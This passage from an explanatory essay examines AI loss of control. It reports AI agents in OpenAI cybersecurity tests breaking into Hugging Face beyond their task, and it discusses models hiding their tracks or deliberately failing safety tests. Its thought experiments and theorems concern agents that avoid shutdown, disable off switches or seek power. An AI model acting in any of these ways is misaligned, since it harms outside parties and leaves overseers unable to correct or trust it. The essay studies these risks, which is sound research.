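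Of the four arguments, this one depends least on what "goal" means, because a limit on what an agent can access works the same way whether the agent has goals, imitates a character or merely follows statistical patterns. However, the argument rests on a forecast about how companies and governments will behave. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people "should" keep AI a tool, which implies that it could become something else. Margaryan likewise wants AI to "remain firmly under human control". All three treat control as something people could lose through bad choices, a possibility that Andreessen's description of AI leaves out.

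### After the attack on Hugging Face

Pinker, Andreessen and Margaryan made these arguments before the July 2026 attack. LeCun, who now runs his own company, AMI Labs, has commented on the attack and has not changed his mind. He told Forlini he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents, which he considers totally preventable. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, and blamed test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed".

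Nobody had asked the agents to break into another company. OpenAI called their actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the cybersecurity tests, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*. LeCun's description is accurate only if "asked" refers to the score the agents were trying to achieve, and in that case they behaved much like Russell's coffee robot. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, the security expert Bruce Schneier makes the same point with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold. Midas could not list every restriction on his wish in advance, and Schneier thinks nobody who gives tasks to an AI agent can either.

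LeCun's explanation also weakens his 2019 position that only incompetent people would build a powerful machine without proper safeguards, because he now says that a leading AI company did something close to this. He can still maintain that better engineering would have prevented the attack. *Yann LeCun: "AI Rule over Humanity Is Science Fiction"* (Park, 2026) reports that he said in Seoul on 12 October that present AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, and that developing AI is safer than building jets as long as there are suitable safety standards. These claims are about capability and safety standards, not evolved drives. The systems' capability can change, and by his own account OpenAI's test environments did not meet the standards he assumes.

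Russell drew the opposite lesson, telling an audience in India that "significant loss of control events" were already happening.

Narayanan and Kapoor have revised their views more than LeCun has. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, they agree with security specialists that OpenAI failed to take adequate precautions, and they say that known methods would have prevented the attack. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They used to write as if control would largely take care of itself, but they now say that controlling AI agents "is not a solved problem" and that people will keep control of more capable ones only by investing enough in it. They call for research into better methods, practical tools based on existing ones, and changes within companies to ensure that staff use them. They expect extra money to achieve more in control than in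 alignment.

They also acknowledge that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking, and paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model. The last mistake is the most damaging to their original case, because slow adoption by hospitals and banks offers no protection against an agent that escapes from its developer's own tests.

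They believe the incidents also support their prediction that trouble would become visible before it became catastrophic. The agents attracted worldwide attention while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. This is evidence for the prediction, but it comes only from incidents that people detected, so it would leave out any agents that hid their tracks well.

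## Do AI systems have goals of their own?

Whether AI systems have goals matters little to Narayanan and Kapoor's case for control, but the disagreement between Andreessen and Bostrom turns on it.

In the minimal sense, a system has a goal if it reliably steers towards an outcome. Margaryan also requires intention, which she says machines lack. Cappelen and Dever have defended the opposite view, that current language models literally have beliefs, desires and intentions. Safety researchers mainly want to know what a system will do, so they have looked for tests that work whichever side is right.

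Whether an AI system has goals is a separate question from whether those goals are its own. An agent that books a flight at its user's request works towards an outcome, but the user chose that outcome. The fear is that an agent might work towards an outcome nobody asked for.

### Four tests for a goal

In the 1980s the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a thing has goals to the extent that treating it as if it had them helps predict its behaviour. Someone playing against a chess program can't follow its calculations but can predict that it will take an undefended queen, because that helps it win. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground adds nothing, since gravity already predicts where the stone will land.

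An object with no goals can pass Dennett's test by luck. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves as if it wanted to stop the water. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to argue for testing instead whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects and it could learn of the change. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

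In one of their examples, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It goes the way it chooses 75% of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right, and otherwise it is on the left. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time. If the ice changed so that the mouse slipped 75% of the time, choosing right would succeed only 30% of the time. A mouse that wanted the cheese and knew about the ice would then choose left to end up on the right, while a mouse that only had a habit of choosing right would keep doing so.

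MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. They compare two ways of predicting what a system does. One is to guess at random, and the other is to assume that it pursues a particular goal with some degree of skill. The score is the amount by which the goal predicts better. For a single choice among *n* actions, the formula is:

score = max over β of the average of [ log p_β(a | s) − log(1/n) ]

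where p_β(a | s) = e^(β·U(a, s)) ÷ Σ e^(β·U(a′, s))

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the action the system takes, and U(a, s) is how much that action is expected to advance the supposed goal. The sum runs over every action a′ the system could have taken. β stands for skill. When β is 0, the formula predicts random behaviour, and when β is very large, it predicts the best action almost every time. The researcher uses whichever β fits the system best, so a clumsy system can still count as having a goal.

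Suppose a mouse can go left or right, sees where the cheese is, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that reached the cheese half the time would score 0. One that always reached it would score 0.69, and so would one that always ran away from it, because the formula measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident, whether the mouse seeks the cheese or avoids it.

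The score depends heavily on which goal the researcher tests. Any system that behaves predictably gets the top score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does, so MacDermott and colleagues think researchers would learn little by scoring a language model on the text it produces. A low score may only mean that nobody has thought of the right goal. Success at an easy task is also weak evidence that a system has that goal. In a small simulated world with a cliff, the score for the intended goal fell when the researchers enlarged the target area, because more kinds of behaviour would reach it.

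The remaining test is whether the system contains a representation of its goal that guides its actions, such as a pattern of internal activity that stands for the place a robot is heading. This test could distinguish between goals that lead to the same behaviour in training, such as collecting keys and opening chests for the agent described earlier. MacDermott and colleagues expected such methods to be more reliable in new situations, but in 2024 they described the study of models' inner workings as still at a very early stage.

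### From the bomb to the AI agent

Kenton and colleagues assess a thermostat themselves. The other answers below come from applying the four tests to a typical example of each device.

| System | Does a goal help to predict it? | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? | How far does a goal beat chance? | Does it represent a goal inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear bomb | No, its wiring is enough | No | A long way, for "detonate only on the right signal" | No |
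| Thermostat | A little: it keeps a room near 20°C | No: if the heater began to cool the room, it would still switch it on in the cold | A long way, for room temperature | Barely: it holds a setting that a person chose |
| Homing missile | Yes: it turns to follow its target | Usually not: with its fins wired the wrong way round, it would turn away | A long way, for closing on the target | Partly: it keeps an estimate of where the target is |
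| Chess program | Yes: it takes an undefended queen | Yes, if it searches through moves and has the new rules | A long way, for winning | Yes: it rates positions by how likely they are to lead to a win |
| Language-model agent | Often, within a task | Often: it can read an error message and try another command | It varies with the task and the goal tested | Partly, in the few cases that researchers have examined |

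The bomb's high score is misleading. The bomb either detonates or does not, and it nearly always does what the signal dictates, so "detonate only on the right signal" predicts its behaviour much better than a coin toss does. A light switch would score equally well. Under the test in *Discovering Agents*, the bomb does not count as an agent, because it would respond to the signal in the same way whether it was above an enemy city or its owner's base.

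Kenton and colleagues conclude that most programs that learn by reinforcement learning fail their test, because nothing in the programs changes once training ends. If their actions began to have different effects, the programs would carry on as before until someone retrained them. The training process as a whole passes, since it would have produced a different program if actions had different effects. A thermostat and its designers also pass when considered together, because designers who knew that the heater cooled the room would have built a different thermostat. On this view, simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

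This verdict only partly applies to a language-model agent. Its weights stay fixed while it works, but it can respond to new text. If a user tells it that a website's "delete" button now saves files, it can change which button it presses without retraining. It therefore often passes the test within a single task, whereas the programs Kenton and colleagues had in mind in 2022 generally could not.

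The homing missile is a harder case for Harari than the bomb because it steers towards an outcome and corrects its course on the way. Yet nobody expects it to take over the world. Its goal comes from the person who fired it and lasts for a few minutes, and it can pursue that goal only by moving its fins. An AI agent that meets an obstacle may look for another method, and how dangerous it is depends more on the range of methods open to it than on whether it passes a test for having a goal.

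### Does competence lead to a single goal?

The usual defence of Omohundro's assumption that capable systems will act like maximisers is that an inconsistent system would waste its resources.

Suppose an AI agent buys computing time for a company and prefers supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A. It has a contract with A. A broker offers to swap that contract for one with C if the agent pays a dollar, and the agent accepts because it prefers C. It then pays a dollar to move from C to B and another to move from B to A. The agent now has its original contract and three dollars less, and the broker can repeat the cycle, which economists call a money pump.

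An agent that ranks all its options in a single order avoids this trap. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet this condition and a few others acts as if it assigned every outcome a number, its utility, and chose the option with the highest utility on average. Some safety researchers concluded that a capable system would behave like a utility maximiser once it had removed the inconsistencies that left it worse off.

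Rohin Shah, a safety researcher now at Google DeepMind, objected in 2018 that this conclusion is nearly empty because any behaviour maximises something. A robot that only twitches is a perfect maximiser if its utility is 1 whenever it twitches and 0 otherwise. No broker can use its preferences to extract money from it, and it has no reason to take over the world. The theorem predicts dangerous behaviour only if the system also has preferences about outcomes in the world, which the theorem doesn't show. MacDermott and colleagues' score faces the same difficulty, so it lets researchers leave a system's own actions out of the list of possible goals.

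The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that an agent can also avoid being exploited without having a complete ranking of its options. A travel agent program with an incomplete ranking might have no preference between a full-price trip to Rome and a trip to Lisbon. It prefers Rome with a $50 discount to Rome at full price, but still has no preference between discounted Rome and Lisbon. No single set of scores fits these preferences, because Lisbon would need the same score as both Rome trips, and the discounted one must score higher than the full-price one.

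The program could lose money by exchanging discounted Rome for Lisbon and then Lisbon for full-price Rome. Thornley proposes that it never accept an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, a program that had given up discounted Rome would refuse to exchange Lisbon for full-price Rome. It would avoid the loss without maximising any single score.

The philosopher Adam Bales examined the argument from avoiding exploitation to maximising utility and concluded that it fails. One practical reason for doubt is that a money pump costs an agent money only if somebody offers it the right series of trades. If nobody does, a system could keep its inconsistent preferences forever.

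Instead of proving Omohundro's assumption, its defenders can argue that selection favours coherent systems. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argued that companies train AI systems for general competence, not for intelligence alone. In the commenter's view, systems that aren't very coherent would struggle to take over the world, but they would also struggle to compete with more coherent ones in the market, and perhaps in training. This is plausible for long tasks. An agent that undid its last step half the time would make no progress on average, so training would discourage that behaviour.

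But this selects for consistency within each task, and a system can have that without all its tasks serving one goal. People can write novels and raise children without doing either for the sake of the other. The objections therefore refute the claim that a theorem makes single-minded AI inevitable. Whether training on ever longer tasks will produce something close to it is still an open question, and answering it requires evidence about real systems.

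### How hard models try

A model may fail at a task because it lacks the skill or because it doesn't use the skill it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the share of its available ability that a model applies to a goal it has been given:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

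Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest two-block tower it could. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. For an 8 cm block, that is 0.8 cm, which averaging 16 measurements would reduce to 0.2 cm. The researchers first tested how accurately each model measured a block when this was its only task, then calculated how tall a tower the model could build if it made full use of this ability.

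Suppose two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. A model could average 17 cm if it made full use of its measuring skill, but its towers average 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15), or 0.5. A model with poor measuring skill could still score 1 by making full use of the skill it has.

Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to it. Many models measured well when measuring was the whole job but took too few measurements when it was only the first step of a larger one. Each model's score was fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts meant to motivate the models helped only a little.

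On this evidence, the models of spring 2025 were more like an employee who cuts corners than Bostrom's relentless maximiser. This is weak reassurance about later systems, because developers want agents that persist, and Everitt and colleagues suggest that their measure could become a training target. They left out models that reason at length before acting, because these models often invented the simulated world's responses. The study measured only how well models pursue goals that people give them, so even a perfect score would not show that a model had a goal of its own.

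### Looking inside a model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internal workings of a language model in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, mazes drawn in text and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. It made more mistakes in bigger and more crowded mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout.

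When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In other mazes, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key 67% of the time.

Nobody had asked for the key in these mazes. The model may have learned from its training text that keys are usually worth having, much as the earlier agent learned to collect them. But it reached the goal in almost 99% of the mazes without a door, so its attraction to the key was weak and did not replace the assigned goal.

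The researchers also trained small programs, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. The activity contained more information about the layout and the longer plan before the model wrote out its reasoning, and more about the next move afterwards.

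This is evidence that a language model can represent a goal internally, at least when the goal is a square in a maze and the model is given the whole maze. An unwanted goal such as gaining influence would be much harder to find, because researchers would not know in advance what to look for. A probe can also pick up information that a model holds but doesn't use.

Arghal and colleagues give two reasons for not relying on behaviour alone. A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, and a model with an unwanted goal may behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, when that is useful to it. They also cite Rajcic and Søgaard, who argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that behavioural measures become unreliable when goals are vague, when the system is uncertain and when several agents interact.

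### Are their preferences consistent?

Another approach is to ask models what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had models choose between outcomes in many scenarios and checked whether a single set of utilities could explain the answers. They found that more capable models had more consistent stated preferences, and they regard this as a sign that models form value systems that no developer programmed. They propose studying and shaping these values before AI systems become more autonomous.

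A model that chose at random between each pair of options would often contradict itself. Three options make three pairs, and so eight possible sets of answers, two of which are circular like the preferences of the agent with the computing contracts. The model would therefore contradict itself a quarter of the time with three options, and the number of contradictions would grow as options were added.

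Khan and colleagues found in 2025 that the preferences researchers measure in language models change with the wording of the questions. If a model chooses A over B when A comes first, but B over A when B does, the test has measured a habit of picking the first option. Even consistent answers may only reflect a well-learned character, and a model need not act on them, as METR found with o3.

The two findings are compatible, because answers can be consistent within one format but change when the format changes. A stable goal should stay the same when the wording changes, so Khan's result is evidence against treating stated preferences as goals. Better evidence of goals would come from agents that gave up something, such as part of their score on a task, to get what they had said they preferred.

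### Consistent errors and random ones

In his 2023 essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued that the fear of a paperclip maximiser assumes a "supercoherent" AI, one that pursues a single goal very consistently. He doubted that greater intelligence brings greater coherence, because people are the cleverest animals and are often inconsistent and self-defeating.

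He and several colleagues have since tested the idea on language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same when it repeats a task, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that always answers 3 has an average squared error of 9, all of it bias. A model that answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it is variance. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", so the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1. If a system is pursuing the wrong goal, its errors should be mostly bias.

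Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their errors became. When repeatedly asked the same question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time, which doesn't look like a settled wish to stay switched on.

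In the Qwen3 family, the random share of errors fell with model size on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias (consistent error) fell faster than their variance (random error), which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. The researchers expect failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

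The critic RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, replied that this measure is a poor guide to danger. It is the share of a model's error that is random, so it can rise while the model becomes more reliable in every way. For example, a small model might have an error of 100, half of it random, and a large one an error of 10, of which 8 is random. The random share rises from 50% to 80%, although the amount of random error falls from 50 to 8. The large model could pursue a goal much more effectively and still count as more incoherent.

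One of the paper's authors replied to RobertM's post, agreeing that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for superintelligence. The revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence". Another reply defended the main idea, arguing that if most of a model's remaining errors are random, an unwanted goal is less likely to be the same across copies or over time, and so would be less dangerous. The author also said that measured trends are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments.

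*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the link between long reasoning and scattered answers. Hard questions make models reason for longer, so the original paper compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. The longer ones were more scattered, though about equally accurate. But a long argument could perhaps justify more of the possible answers than a short one. If so, the scatter comes from the questions rather than the models.

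Even if the trend is real, developers can work against it. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves the bias unchanged. Averaging 16 answers from the imaginary large model would cut its random error from 8 to 0.5, and 80% of the remaining error would be consistent. Averaging is harder for an agent that cannot undo its actions, but it could still compare several plans before acting.

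The paper also warns about rewarding the wrong thing, which fits the classical argument quite well. Its tasks had clear right answers, so there was little danger of this in the experiments. Where developers do make this mistake, Hägele and colleagues worry that the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve, because a better model would pursue the mistaken objective more consistently. Their results are therefore some evidence against goals that arise spontaneously, but not against those produced by a badly chosen reward.

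### How much of a goal the argument needs

Stronger evidence would come from situations where an intended goal and an unintended one lead to different actions, as in the level with many keys and few chests. Researchers would have to predict the unintended goal beforehand. If an agent then pursued it in unrelated tasks, under different wordings and in most of its attempts, chance and habit would be poor explanations. Researchers could also find the internal pattern that seems to represent the goal, change it and see whether the agent's plans change to match. They would need to run these tests on current agents doing long tasks, since the models in these studies are small or more than a year old.

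It is harder to show that a system has no goal of its own, because neither good behaviour nor a search of its internal activity can rule out a goal that nobody thought to look for.

Several arguments for worrying about loss of control don't require proof that AI systems have goals of their own. Passive loss of control can happen even if the system has no goals. An agent that breaks a rule to finish its task needs only the weakest kind of goal, which may come from the user and last an hour. To get round an attempt to stop it partway through, the agent must also be able to change its method when something blocks it, which agents can often do within a task.

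Other parts of the argument assume much more about a system's goals. A system that behaved well for months in order to do something else later would need a goal that lasted from one task to the next and some representation of its own situation. Thousands of copies working together against people would need goals similar enough for cooperation to benefit them, and random differences between copies would make cooperation harder. The evidence on language models so far supports short-lived goals within a task more than lasting ones.

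A lasting goal would not have to be perfectly consistent, though. The commenter who answered Sohl-Dickstein was planning for AI systems about as inconsistent as people. Another commenter, on RobertM's post, pointed out that a sufficiently more capable system could permanently disempower its rivals even if it was less coherent than they were. People, for example, have taken land from many other animals without agreeing on a single purpose for it.

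## Would such goals lead a system to seek power?

Bostrom gave informal reasons to expect that a future AI system with a lasting goal of its own would protect itself and gather resources, so people might be able to predict this behaviour without knowing the goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to turn part of this claim into a theorem. They wanted to know whether the fear of power-seeking AI has a mathematical basis or comes only from treating machines like people, as LeCun and Zador had argued. Critics mostly dispute how far the result applies to real machines, rather than the mathematics.

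### States, rewards and power

The theorem is about Markov decision processes, the kind of model Russell used for his coffee robot, with a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent collects each time step it spends there. Because rewards depend on states, not actions, the model excludes the twitching robot described by Shah, who co-wrote the paper, unless a state records each twitch.

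A discount rate, γ, sets how patient the agent is. When γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its value and a reward two steps away for 81%. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible total of discounted rewards. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies as a stand-in for high intelligence.

They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they measure it by averaging over many reward functions:

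POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [ V\*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

Here *s* is a state, R is a reward function and V\* is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get under R starting from *s*. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent is already there and can't change that. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

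Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or stay on and then settle for good in one of three other states. Each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. If the agent shuts down, it gets the reward of that one state, which is 1/2 on average, so its power there is 1/2. If it stays on, it can pick the best of three states, and the highest of three such random numbers is 3/4 on average, so staying on gives it more power.

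### What "most" means

Suppose the four final states have rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. A patient agent spends so long in its final state that the rewards along the way hardly matter, so it heads for whichever state has the 4. Shutdown has the 4 in six of the 24 possible orders. In the other 18, A, B or C has it, so the agent does best by staying on.

Turner and colleagues mean this kind of count when they write that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. They group each reward function into a family with every other function that assigns the same rewards to the states in a different arrangement. The theorem holds if, in every family, at least as many functions favour staying on as favour shutdown. A designer might give shutdown a reward of 100 and the other final states, A, B and C, a reward of 0. The designer's agent would still shut down, even though the other three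 functions in the family put the 100 at A, B or C and so favour staying on.

The majority grows with the number of options. If the agent could settle in any of 99 other states, shutdown would be best in only 1% of cases. Turner and colleagues apply the result to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player. A caught player ends up in a single "game over" state, while a living player has thousands of other possible futures. A patient, optimal player would therefore avoid the ghosts under most reward functions, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's real score.

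A completely impatient agent (γ = 0) considers only the next state. Shutdown is then as likely to have the higher reward as the state the agent would enter by staying on, so the 18 to 6 majority becomes an even split.

The theorem confirms what Russell told LeCun and Zador, that a machine can have a reason to avoid shutdown without a survival instinct. But an optimal agent doesn't always seek power. In one of the paper's counterexamples, with rewards drawn at random, the move that leads to more power is the best first move only a third of the time. The model also assumes that the agent sees everything relevant about its world and never makes a mistake, which isn't true of any trained system. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they state that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

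Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption that the agent is optimal. They found that decision procedures tend to seek power if they are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing their settings, such as the reward function, can redirect them to different outcomes.

The small case suggests why the agent doesn't have to be perfect. A clumsy agent might reach its best final state 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time. It would stay on 90% of the time in the 18 orders that favour staying on and 30% of the time in the other six, for an average of 75%. An agent that picked its final state blindly would also stay on 75% of the time. The majority doesn't depend on intelligence, because it comes from three of the four final states requiring the agent to stay on. Intelligence matters when staying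 on requires a sacrifice, because a capable agent whose goal favoured staying on would make that sacrifice and a blind one would not.

### Useful, pursued, or pursued at any cost

Thorstad thinks that arguments about power-seeking run together three claims of very different strength:

- Power would help agents to achieve many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
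- They would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

The argument for catastrophe depends on the last claim, but most of the evidence supports the first. An agent with several goals may refuse to sacrifice the others for one of them. Money, for example, would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

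Even for an agent with no scruples, the first claim can be true without the second, because the drawbacks of seeking power can outweigh its usefulness. Carlsmith gives the example of a billion-dollar company, which few people try to start. Some people reply that a superintelligence would face very few drawbacks in acquiring resources. Gallow answers in *Instrumental Divergence* that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes knowledge of what the superintelligence wants. That is a fair point about drawbacks such as guilt or boredom, but it is less convincing about the chance of failure, which should fall as an agent becomes more capable, whatever it wants.

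In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that we can't judge even the first claim, that power helps with most goals, without an account of what it means to promote a goal. On one account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved. Sharadin doubts that either this account or a rival one supports the frightening conclusion.

The second and third claims differ in degree. Cappelen and colleagues compare AI systems to countries, which seek power but don't usually obliterate every competitor, perhaps because they place at least a modest value on their competitors' people. Thorstad describes how badly misaligned a system would have to be to go further. It might see far too little wrong with disempowering people, or value something else so much that an attainable amount of it outweighed the wrong. Suppose a system counts each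 paperclip as one point and the disempowerment of humanity as minus a trillion. It would accept disempowerment in exchange for two trillion paperclips, unless paperclips beyond the first billion earned no points.

### Three objections to the theorem

Thorstad's first objection is that Turner and colleagues prove a result about shutdown, but the argument has to show that a system would try to take over the world. The theorem would help to explain why people couldn't simply switch off a system that was already trying, but not why it would try. In the theorem, power means only being in a good position to achieve one's goals, and an agent could want that for a benign purpose such as saving the whales.

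The chess robot from Omohundro's paper shows how large the gap can be. With 10,000 future wins at stake, it gained by spending the time of five games on disabling its off switch. Suppose this leaves a 0.01% chance that somebody will find another way to stop it. Removing that risk would save one win on average, so a war against humanity that took the time of 1,000 games would lose the robot far more wins than it saved. The calculation changes if the war would also give the robot much more computing time, or if people would otherwise keep trying to stop it.

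The objection is therefore sound about conquest, but a system that resists shutdown would be a serious problem even if it sought no further power, because people couldn't correct its mistakes, including seriously harmful ones.

The second objection is that the danger may be easy to remove. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as ones where the agent only counts sheep. The agent can move around within Dreamland but never leave it. In the small case, nine Dreamland states could replace shutdown. The agent would then have twelve possible final states, and each would be best equally often if all the rewards were different. The count would be 9 to 3 in favour of Dreamland, compared with 18 to 6 in favour of staying out of shutdown before the change.

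If the number of states available is a good guide to behaviour, designers can make AI systems safe by giving them a harmless option with many states. If it isn't, because a clever agent would see that nine ways of counting sheep are much the same, then the number of states was never a good reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown. Thorstad is very sympathetic to the idea that an agent would treat these states as much the same, but he thinks anyone who says so has given up the kind of argument used to reach the theorem's conclusion.

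Defenders could answer that the nine states should count as one, because hardly any goal would distinguish between them, and this would restore the majority of 18 to 6. But the same reasoning applies to A, B and C. A robot that only wants to deliver one cup of coffee has no reason, after delivering it, to prefer any of the three to the others or to shutdown. An agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible would find large differences between them. So the count is meaningful only after someone decides which differences the agent cares about, and the theorem was supposed to work without that knowledge.

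The third and most fundamental objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, regardless of how most rearrangements of them would lead it to act. The number of such rearrangements would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad asks whether he is lucky to want to help an old lady across the street when he could rob, blackmail or murder her. There are again 24 ways to rank the four outcomes, and 18 put a crime first. That does not mean he had a 75% chance of growing up a criminal, because his upbringing did not give him a ranking at random.

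He thinks the same applies to AI systems that can learn values, even from imperfect training. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They accept that some reward functions are more likely than others because designers usually try to specify good ones, but add that it may be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The coffee robot example supports their point, since its designer meant well and its reward still favoured disabling the off switch. But that argument relies on a particular kind of mistake rather than on counting rearrangements.

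### Goals drawn at random

Gallow takes a different approach and assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence's desires are random. He assigns probabilities to all the desires that his imaginary superintelligence, Sia, could have, and works out which choices those desires would make rational. If Sia has *n* options and chooses one of them with a probability above 1/*n*, he counts this as a bias towards that option.

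He found three such biases. Sia would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and give it more choices later. He found no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or improving its own mind. For example, if Sia's only goal were to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire resources would delay the milk.

One critic of a draft objected that Gallow began with one-off decisions, although instrumental convergence is about an agent putting itself in a better position for later. Gallow replied that he started with the easy cases and then extended the results to sequences of decisions. He also warns that having more choices later is not the same as having more power in the ordinary sense. Thorstad cites Gallow's suggestion that disempowering people might even reduce a system's options by leaving it fewer agents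 to interact with.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to Gallow and to earlier work by Thorstad. He agrees that nobody had yet given a satisfactory general proof that agents tend to seek power, and he tries to supply part of one. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and of probabilities for those outcomes, that it can bring about. If one option lets an agent do everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the option extends what the agent can do in every direction, such an agent is practically certain to choose it.

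On this measure survival usually counts as power, since an agent that stays on can normally get whatever would have happened after its shutdown by doing nothing. So does free information, which an agent can always ignore. Most real choices are harder to rank because each option gives something up. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one an agent with random goals will prefer. With four possible outcomes, his proof compares these two options:

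| Option | Chance of a good outcome if three of the four are good | Chance of a good outcome if only one is good |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely | 100% | 33% |
| Make any one outcome 50% likely, with the rest equally likely | 83% | 50% |

An agent may have to choose between ruling out a bad outcome and making a good one likelier. It will prefer the first option if it is happy with most outcomes, and the second if it is happy with only one. No definition of power ranks the two options in a way that predicts both choices, so an observer has to know something about the agent's goals to predict what it will choose.

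The difficulty disappears for an agent that could get close to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with nearly any goal would want such power, and how much it would risk to get it depends on how well it expects to do without it. Suppose the agent's best outcome is worth 1, its worst is worth 0, and a failed attempt at absolute power leads to the worst. If it expects 0.5 from cooperating with people, it should try for absolute power whenever its chance of success is above 50%. If it expects 0.95 from cooperating, it should try only when its chance is above 95%. Giving AI systems good prospects without power would therefore make them less dangerous, as long as absolute power stayed difficult to get.

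Tarsney concludes that the claim that agents tend to seek power has some truth but may be of limited use for prediction. It might have very little predictive value in a world of many competing agents, where pursuing power is risky and means giving up a quiet life. He adds that one agent's power doesn't always come at another's expense. If several friends order a pizza and each would go along with anyone's choice of topping, all of them have absolute power over the pizza. One friend's power would reduce another's only if they disagreed and were unwilling to give way.

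He doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random. He also points out that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about, so critics who show only that the tendency is weak haven't shown that people are safe.

### Must a rational agent keep its goal?

Omohundro and Bostrom both argued that an agent will protect its goal from change, because changing the goal would make the original one less likely to be achieved. A chess robot that switched to draughts, for example, would win fewer games of chess. Gallow's results support this claim. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to protect its goal.

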